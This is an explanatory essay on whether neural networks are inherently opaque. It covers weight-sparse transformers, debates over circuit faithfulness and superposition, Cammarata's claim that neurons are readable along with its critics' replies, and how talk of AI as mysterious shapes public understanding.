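Researchers can test whether opacity is inevitable by building two models that predict text equally well and checking whether one is easier to explain. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

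The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when they fixed everything else at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and 9 connections, and works like this:

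1. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later part of the model, called an attention head, uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
4. The copied value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then leave out the second bracket. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about unusual inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit.

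Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because the chips used for AI multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros scattered among them don't reduce the work. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights have smaller circuits and make better predictions, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this was still difficult a year later.

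The OpenAI researchers don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the most capable models. They have instead tried using them to study dense models, by training a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into a dense model's and back. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They call these results preliminary, and accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

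### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A search for the smallest circuit that performs a task may find one that the model doesn't use. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for any model to learn such a rule. The real task it was based on, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

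In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, and many of the searches found circuits that failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model still got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been doing something else.

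Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori also set the removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI used their average values, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. The 16-fold difference is therefore evidence that sparse models are easier to explain, but nobody yet knows how much of that difference would remain if the search accepted only faithful circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, noted where in a set of texts the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "at the words *import* and *from*". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere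 else undid at most 25%. To count as reliable, a rule also had to hold up across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

The sparse story model also has only about 2% as many nonzero weights as its dense counterpart, so roughly 50 times fewer weights lack a rule. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no rule. The rules could only refer to nearby words, so they would have missed weights that respond to meaning. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it does.

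### Readable concepts in a larger model

Other designs cost much less but make less of the model readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Its developers labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts and trained the model to pass its predictions through a layer that represents those concepts. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added and can increase or reduce its influence.

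On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues found that in smaller models the concept layer slightly reduced performance, and that this reduction did not grow as they increased the computing power a thousandfold. By their own measures, the larger models were also easier to interpret.

This counts against the idea that a more legible model must fall further behind as models grow. However, the concept layer comes after an ordinary transformer, so, as with Rudin's bird classifier, people can read the last step of the calculation but not the steps that produce the concepts. Some of the prediction also bypasses the named concepts through a part the developers left unlabelled. People can therefore find out which concepts led to a word, but may not be able to find out how the model solved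 an equation.

### What each side would have to show

Those who think opacity is inevitable need evidence about many different designs, since the failure of one doesn't rule out the rest. They would have to name a level of performance and a question, then show that the question takes about as much effort to answer for every design that reaches that level. A mathematical proof would be better still, but existing theorems don't relate a model's skill at predicting text to how hard it is to understand. OpenAI found a large difference between models with the same loss, which counts against a general version of the claim. This result doesn't refute 1a3orn's prediction, which was about much more capable models.

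Those who think legible designs can compete have to build a legible model that matches a capable one, then show in a fair comparison that people can answer more questions about the legible model. They should choose the questions at random instead of favoring simple-looking cases, as OpenAI's researchers did when they hand-picked the three circuits they studied. The explanations would also have to pass checks like Drori's, so that a method that "explains" nonsense tasks gets no credit.

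A good test would be to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, as OpenAI's researchers have suggested. If the difference in circuit size shrank towards zero as the models improved, the case that opacity is inevitable would be much stronger. If the difference held up under a stricter search, the remaining obstacle would be the price, and it would still be possible to run a model that costs a hundred times as much.

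## A worked case: are the neurons of language models legible?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire, argues that ordinary models are already readable. If so, nobody would need to build special readable ones. The essay rejects the view that networks are tangled, although Cammarata earlier helped publish some of the best-known evidence for it.

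The essay caused a public argument. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, mentions one researcher who called the essay a major moment in the history of science, and another who wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the parts examined in one model have a clear main job. The two estimates seem too far apart for both to be right.

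### Five features in two dimensions

The essay's main target is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A direction here is a pattern of activations. In a layer with two neurons, each pattern is a pair of numbers, which we can draw as an arrow on paper. No more than two arrows can all be at right angles to each other, so the layer can keep only two features completely separate.

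Five features fit if their arrows may overlap. Spaced evenly, like the points of a star, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. To store the features that are present, the network adds up their arrows. To read a feature out again, it measures how far the sum reaches along that feature's arrow, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Here x holds the five original values, h the two stored numbers, and x′ the five values the network reads out. The columns of W are the arrows. If each arrow has length 1, a feature adds 0.31 to the reading for each of its neighbours and −0.81 to the readings for the other two. A bias of −0.31 cancels the first kind of overlap, and the ReLU removes the second:

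| Features present | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature occurs, the network outputs the correct one, and slightly longer arrows with a matching bias would raise the 0.69 to 1. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, they disturb each other, an effect called interference, and the network misses both and outputs feature 2, which isn't present.

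The space saved is worth the interference only if the features are rare. If the features occur independently and each is present in half of inputs, at least two occur together in 81% of inputs, which makes the scheme useless. If each is present in 1% of inputs, at least two occur together in about 0.1% of them.

Larger layers have much more room. In 10,000 dimensions, at most 10,000 arrows can all be at right angles to each other. But if a hundred billion arrows were drawn at random, every pair would probably be within six degrees of a right angle. A layer of this size could store far more features than it has units, as long as few features are present at once.

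### What the toy models showed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, checked whether training actually produces such arrangements. They invented features that were 0 with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They made some features more important than others and trained small networks to reduce

loss = sum over all features of importance × (original value − value read out)²

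With 20 features and five hidden units, a network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the network did the same if every feature was always present. As the researchers made the features rarer, this network began to store more than five, first in pairs whose arrows pointed in opposite directions and then in other arrangements. Networks with 80 features and 20 units gave similar results.

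The experiments prove that superposition can happen and that ordinary training can lead to it, but they are weaker evidence about language models. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They chose the features in their experiments and made them rare, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's features.

The hidden units in these networks also have no ReLU of their own, so the example of five features in two dimensions is not strictly about neurons. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for units that have such a function, because it makes features more likely to line up with single units during training. In another experiment, their networks calculated absolute values in superposition, so superposition isn't limited to storage.

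### Why neurons looked like the wrong unit

If a network uses superposition, looking at its units one at a time is confusing. Suppose the arrow for feature 1 points along the first unit's axis. That unit's activation then rises for features 1, 2 and 5 and falls for 3 and 4, so it seems to be related to all five. The features are distinct, but they don't match the units one-to-one.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The LessWrong forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and that superposition is only one possible explanation of it.

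Researchers often found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. The most famous was in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It appeared in *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others, which was hopeful on the whole and described how the network recognizes a dog's head by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The neurons of language models seemed harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

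If superposition is the cause, researchers have to recover the features before they can study anything else, and they use sparse autoencoders to do this. In the five-feature example, a successful autoencoder would take the two activations and return the five features. But the tests described earlier showed that autoencoders often miss features. If single neurons were readable, researchers could skip the recovery step.

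Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. The LessWrong post gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y, using the identity

x·y = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Suppose a network stores only two quantities, x and y. Some of its neurons will respond to x + y. A researcher who changes one input at a time will find that such a neuron reacts to both, and may call it polysemantic. A commenter on the post imagines a similar case, in which a researcher who has never studied thermodynamics finds something in a model that rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Because the researcher doesn't know about entropy, these look like two unrelated jobs.

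### The cat, the car and the dog

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was a case of this kind. Early researchers often studied a neuron by starting with a meaningless picture and having a program adjust the pixels until the neuron's activation was as high as possible. According to *推翻一切！* (高, 2026), a Chinese press article on the essay, InceptionV1's training pictures contained so many cats and dogs that the adjusted pictures picked up whiskers and fur, even where these had little to do with the neuron's function.

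Cammarata's team kept the adjustments closer to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what made the neuron's activation most negative. On their reading, the neuron detects a V shape, which both a cat's face and the front of a car contain. Foxes' faces, flames and the water jets of a fireboat raise its activation, while balls, wheels and round faces lower it.

This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers cases the older description would have got wrong, such as flames. It is also easy to test further, for example with V-shaped objects the team never looked at. But it concerns one neuron in an old image classifier.

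The other reinterpretation matters more for the theory. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of unrelated neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. *Zoom In* presented the circuit as an example of superposition. Cammarata has never seen another such circuit, and doesn't know of anyone who has published one.

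The essay now says that no later neuron takes that combination as input. According to 高, the team traced the connections, ablated parts of the circuit, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. They feed later circuits for both cars and dogs. They had looked like dog neurons because the training pictures contained many more dogs than cars.

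If the new reading is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real network is not superposition. InceptionV1 may still contain superposition, though. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network and found curve detectors that earlier researchers had not found among its individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Explaining the V-shaped neuron and the car circuit doesn't account for these findings.

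### Image models of different sizes

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports a comparison with ConvNeXt, a modern design in which each layer adds its result to that of the layer before. ConvNeXt had the same training data and was about the same size, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

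But Cammarata was using better tools as well as a better network, and 高 reports that InceptionV1 itself looks much clearer with the new tools. To find out how much the network's design contributes, people would have to rate neurons from both networks with the same tools, without knowing which network each neuron came from.

Cammarata also trained the modern network at sizes varying by a factor of 300. If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, small networks should be short of space and mix unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate neurons for particular kinds.

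DeepTech深科技 describes a harsher version of this test, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The original layer had neurons for curves at particular angles. The new neurons responded to broader patterns, such as continuous curves or closed loops, rather than to arbitrary mixtures.

These results are evidence against the idea that a network with too few neurons always uses superposition. But curves are common in photographs, and in the toy models superposition appeared only when features were rare. The evidence would be stronger if the missing neurons had been for things that seldom appear, such as particular breeds of dog.

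### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative explanation for most polysemantic neurons is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron first responds to one thing during training and then extends step by step to related things. In a language model, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated. Another example, from image models, is a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that ends up responding to broccoli as well.

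This idea can explain too much, because almost any two things are related by some chain of associations. One could link cats to cars through pets and trips to the vet, and the chain would sound plausible whether or not any network used it. If an explanation like this would fit every possible neuron, it is not evidence that neurons are orderly.

There are at least two ways to test the idea. One is to look at copies of the network saved during training. If "diy" was the intermediate step, the neuron should respond to it before it responds to "do it yourself". Cammarata reports watching neurons grow in this way and says the pattern held everywhere.

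The other way to test an explanation is to make predictions from it. DeepTech深科技 describes a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which AI agents used the explanations to write new texts that should activate the neuron and texts with similar meanings that should not. Among the explanations that could be tested, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. Because the two kinds of text were similar, the agents could not succeed by naming only the right general topic, and vague chains of association would have done worse. Even so, about a quarter of the predicted activations did not appear, and an explanation can pass this test without covering everything a neuron responds to.

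### What the figure of 90% counts

In recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate *poles*, each of which may have its own job. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B gave these estimates:

| Share of neuron poles | Judgement |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
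| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2% to 4% | Not yet understood |

The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. But the 90% figure is a share of poles, and each neuron has two, one for each sign. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and even in those neurons the two jobs could differ.

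The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron in the essay activates strongly on texts about the *Titanic* and weakly on stories about other voyages and descriptions of steam engines. Whether this neuron responds to one subject or several is partly a matter of taste. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata warns readers not to rely too much on any single score, and included one only because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

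The 90% and OpenAI's result from 2023 were obtained with different models, tools and criteria, as DeepTech深科技 notes, so comparing them doesn't show that interpretability has improved fiftyfold. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, says that its most generous measure counted about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable. The choice of criterion alone can change such a figure greatly. The 1.7% corresponds to 5,203 neurons whose descriptions captured more than half of the variation in their activity, about five times as many as reached the stricter score of 0.8.

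### The tests in the November paper

The essay was presented as a working hypothesis, and its estimates for language models were preliminary. In November, Tigges and colleagues, five Goodfire researchers including Cammarata, published more systematic tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They considered three ways neurons could be bad units of analysis. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might respond strongly to too many different things for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

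First, they measured how many neurons matter at once. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, so on average the model depends mostly on a small share of these neurons for each token. But a small rise in loss doesn't rule out large omissions. Discussing sparse autoencoders, Bushnaq suggested that missing half of a model's features, or even 90%, might barely affect the loss.

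Next, they traced which earlier parts of the model activate each neuron and which later parts use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activations into *modes*, according to the job the activations do. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This method counts jobs more strictly than looking for a common theme in a list of texts, because it considers how the model uses the neuron's output. They used random directions as a baseline.

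Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested it in three ways.

- *Detection.* A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* A model estimated the neuron's activation token by token from its description, in passages where the neuron was strongly active. These estimates undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo.
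- *Writing.* Agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests. A description can pass the detection test by naming roughly the right subject, since a random passage is usually about something else. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time, both for passages that activate it and for passages that don't. On ordinary text, only about 2% of the passages the judge picked would activate the neuron. To do well in the simulation test, a description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates at each word, and the result has to be useful to the rest of the model.

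Tigges and colleagues limit their conclusions to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% for each neuron, and grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their conclusions are narrower than the claim in the essay's title.

### Who has an interest in the answer

Goodfire's business is interpretability. Its *Intentional Design* describes the company's work as developing the science and technology to steer how models are trained. Such steering is easier to offer if models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

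This is a reason to give extra weight to work by people outside the company, but it doesn't make the results wrong. Cammarata had also built a reputation on the evidence that the essay rejects, and put that reputation at risk by changing position.

In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap asked what each neuron adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This can be true even if neurons respond to many different inputs, because a neuron can add the same thing each time. For example, one neuron adds "John" in two unrelated contexts. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

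Facts were harder to trace to single neurons. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons were generally related to the fact's subject. So knowing what one neuron does seldom shows where a fact is stored.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. These results are good for a method that needs no extra training, but they don't suggest that reading neurons has made other tools unnecessary.

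### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% figure came from one model. In the 23-model study by inneratom-ai, which also allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9%, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The number rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, though only 1.4-fold in Granite. The smallest Qwen3 model needed about 31,000 neurons per token, and a 14-billion-parameter one needed about 187,000.

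Even a small unexplained share can therefore amount to many neurons. If 3% of those 187,000 neurons could not be explained, as Cammarata estimated for a larger model from the same family, the model would use more than 5,600 unexplained neurons for every token.

inneratom-ai also found that the choice of neurons flatters Goodfire's result. Besides the groups that the router chooses, the model has a shared group that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If those neurons count too, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all of them together, 12% were enough to stay within the limit. That is still a small minority, so the finding survives in a weaker form.

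The router may partly explain why neurons in these groups look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations occur on only a few different tokens. Each group receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so a neuron that receives only punctuation will look like a punctuation neuron whatever it computes. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens by a standard grouping method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. Goodfire's model may differ, because its router depends much less on what the token is.

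### The choice of texts

In another objection, testingthewaters argues that the difficulty of interpreting a model depends on the data, and asks what Goodfire's test prompts and documents contained. People took up mechanistic interpretability largely because models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in unfamiliar situations. If the test texts resemble ordinary web pages, the results mostly concern situations where the models were never very puzzling.

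Besides nonsense and jailbreaks, testingthewaters suggests prompts with a new pattern that the model has to work out on the spot. One could invent a small random system with hidden states, give the model a list of observations from it, and ask for the next one. No neuron can already have a role specific to that system, because the system didn't exist during training. To explain the answer, a researcher would have to find out how the model combines neurons to learn the pattern.

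This objection leaves the results on familiar text intact, but the claim of legibility is still untested on jailbreaks and new patterns. Anyone with the weights could run the experiments. Tigges and colleagues took a small step in this direction when their agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than any natural text. But the agents designed those texts to fit the neurons' descriptions, whereas jailbreaks and new patterns would be chosen without regard to them.

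### A place where superposition may survive

Even if most neurons are readable, other parts of a language model may not be. Its layers pass information through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. These numbers have no activation function of their own, so they resemble the hidden units in the toy models more closely than neurons do.

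Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and saving space matters much more in the residual stream. Correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another method for taking models apart found fewer active components than there are neurons, which suggests that space isn't scarce in the neurons.

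Most of this is theoretical, but if correct, it would reconcile much of the evidence. Elhage and colleagues would be right that superposition happens, and Cammarata would be right that it isn't the main problem with neurons. Researchers could then describe what individual neurons do and still have trouble interpreting the signals that pass between them.

### What the critics dispute

According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" was a fair description of some of the October claims about language models, but it is less fair after the November tests, which could have failed. His second criticism stands unless somebody uses readable neurons to explain something that other methods could not.

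Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. This dispute is partly about what the word means, and defining it by what a reader can do would settle it. Reading a neuron could mean being able to predict which texts activate it, or being able to say what difference it makes to an answer.

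The figure of less than 0.01% comes from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata has since acknowledged that some people took the claims too far. According to Newsroom America, Cammarata said that the good news has limits and isn't a full solution, and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

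That last concession brings the two sides closer together than the headlines suggest. With the blanks in the claims filled in, the main findings support these statements:

| Finding | Testable claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Without the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups, loss rises by 2.9% | For typical text, this model's predictions depend mostly on a minority of neurons at a time | Rare cases, and what the remaining neurons do together |
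| 95% detection | With a description, a judge model can usually tell passages that activate a neuron from random ones | Whether it can also reject passages that are nearly right |
| 73% of restorable damage undone | Descriptions can often stand in for one neuron's strong activations | Replacing many neurons at once, when errors add up |
| About 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job | Researchers with the weights and AI agents can say briefly what most poles respond to | Whether independent raters would agree |
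| Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer | A neuron's contribution at a given moment usually has one subject | How thousands of contributions produce an answer |

If independent researchers confirm these results, the results will refute the claim, which many people believed in 2023, that present methods cannot describe most neurons in a language model. The findings do not show that researchers can explain why a model wrote a particular answer. Circuits made of neurons are better evidence on that question than any score for single neurons, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research lab Transluce with showing that such circuits can be small and faithful.

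### Why 90% and 0.01% can both be true

Cammarata's figure is a share of neuron poles in one model whose weights are public, while Hilton's is a share of the "inner workings" of top-tier models. As Newsroom America reports it, Hilton's figure has no unit, so nobody could check whether the right number is 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Readers who ask how Cammarata counted jobs should also ask what Hilton would count as 1%. Hilton's figure expresses an expert's opinion that very little is understood.

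The small exclusive-or network shows how far apart the two kinds of figure can be. Describing its two hidden neurons as a counter and a detector of "both" covers 100% of them. But those descriptions leave out the output weights, which the network's behavior also depends on. With the actual weights of 1 and −2, the output for two 1s is 0. Changing the second weight to +2 would make that output 4 without changing the description of either neuron.

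A network with two hidden neurons has only two such weights to look up. In a language model, an answer can depend on many neurons in succession, so gaps in the descriptions add up as well. Suppose that explaining one answer fully requires understanding 88 neurons, and that researchers understand each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. They would understand all 88 for

0.9⁸⁸ ≈ 0.009%

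of answers. This calculation is only an illustration. A useful explanation can leave out minor neurons, and the neurons that researchers fail to understand may occur together. But it shows that someone could accept Cammarata's estimate in full and still say that people understand less than 0.01% of what a model does.

Hilton's organisation, ARC, also sets the demanding standard described earlier, that an explanation must let someone estimate a model's accuracy from its weights. Descriptions of neurons may not meet that standard, but they may be enough for an engineer who only wants to find the neurons behind an unwanted topic and reduce their activity.

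inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that may soon provide an independent check of the 90% figure. The result will be most informative if the raters don't know which activations come from real neurons and which from random directions, and if they agree beforehand on what counts as one job.

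## How talk of mystery affects the public and experts

Hilton objected to Cammarata's essay partly because of its effect on the public. Claims that nobody understands AI also affect the public, and journalists have repeated them for at least a decade. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, an article in Nautilus magazine from about 2016, told readers that nobody knew quite how neural networks worked, so no one could predict when they might fail.

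The second claim doesn't follow from the first, as a case in the same article shows. A medical team in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model, including neural networks, to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which treated asthma as a reason to send patients home. The hospital had always put pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care, where they did so well that the records made asthma look protective. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same thing from the same records, so the team predicted a dangerous failure without explaining the networks.

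Journalists have also given doubtful reasons why nobody can explain what language models produce. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) blamed "the sheer inhuman number of variables" behind each word of a model's output. But the number of parameters doesn't show that a particular answer has no short explanation. Part of the article's evidence was a reply from ChatGPT, which a person at OpenAI had checked. The reply quoted OpenAI researchers as saying that they had "not yet developed" understandable explanations of particular outputs. Saying that such explanations don't exist yet is a much weaker claim than blaming the size of the models, which are still growing.

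Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) was more careful. It told readers that understanding was almost the only thing researchers hadn't achieved, but also that their work had helped explain how models represent concepts and carry out some simple tasks.

### Magical and accurate

Campolo and Crawford (2020) argue in *Enchanted Determinism* that talk of mystery protects the people who build AI. They use the term *enchanted determinism* for talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and character. The "determinism" occurs when institutions use the results to sort people, who then have little chance to object.

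The word "enchanted" alludes to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought modern people had stopped believing in mysterious forces and assumed they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning fits this picture badly because it consists entirely of calculation, yet experts cannot fully explain its success. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "still a kind of magic".

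Some of the other experts whom Campolo and Crawford quote were complaining. François Chollet of Google described the improvised ways people adjust learning algorithms as "folklore and magic spells", and Ali Rahimi, also of Google, compared the field to alchemy. Campolo and Crawford include critics deliberately, because they think talk of magic matters more when it comes from experts, critics and the public alike. But calling a method alchemy does little to protect it from criticism.

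One of Campolo and Crawford's main examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reporter for *Wired* called one of its moves beautiful and wrote of AI's "rather mysterious talents". Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo had only analysed the patterns of "every possible move" in a huge collection of games. This is wrong, because Go has far too many possible moves for any computer to examine them all. AlphaGo used one trained network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and searched ahead from there. Nobody can state in a few rules how those networks judge a position, and Campolo and Crawford's account removes the mystery partly by leaving this out.

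Their other main example, a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, is stronger. It tested whether a computer could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simple statistical model used the scores to classify the face. The model was right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women, while people recruited online were right for 61% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. They suggested that hormones before birth might explain the link, a disputed theory that their data did not test.

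In this case, talk of mystery replaced an explanation that researchers could have looked for. People choose their own dating photographs, so the model might have relied on poses, glasses or make-up instead of the shape of the face. To find out, researchers could photograph volunteers in the same pose and lighting, without glasses or make-up, and run the model on those photographs.

The claim of accuracy also needs checking. Campolo and Crawford point out that the study included only white people, and that beating one group of online workers is weak evidence of what humans can do. The 81% figure would also mean much less outside the study. Suppose 5 in every 100 men are gay, and a classifier is right about 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men. It would correctly identify about 4 of the 5 gay men but also label about 18 of the 95 straight men as gay, so only about 18% of the men it picked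 out would be gay.

### When a mystery has a simple explanation

Campolo and Crawford also discuss *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In a famous case, researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for people to see, and an image classifier then confidently called it a gibbon. Campolo and Crawford see such failures as a darker side of deep learning's "enchanted" powers, because people find them hard to notice, understand or control.

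But the researchers who made the panda picture, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, also offered an explanation. They argued that the networks respond too linearly. In a linear model, if someone changes every input by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the output, then

change in output = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers, every weight has a size of 0.01, and the change to each number is also 0.01. The output rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, which could easily be enough to change the answer, even though each number has hardly moved. Real networks are not fully linear, so this is only part of the story. It still makes the panda look much less like magic.

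Nautilus describes a similar surprise in hardware, from a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used software to design a circuit that could distinguish two tones. After thousands of rounds of rearranging parts, the software found a circuit that worked almost perfectly. Some of its components were not connected to the rest, but the circuit failed without them. Thompson took it apart and found that these components affected their neighbours through weak electrical fields. This also explained why the design stopped working when he copied it to other components or the temperature changed.

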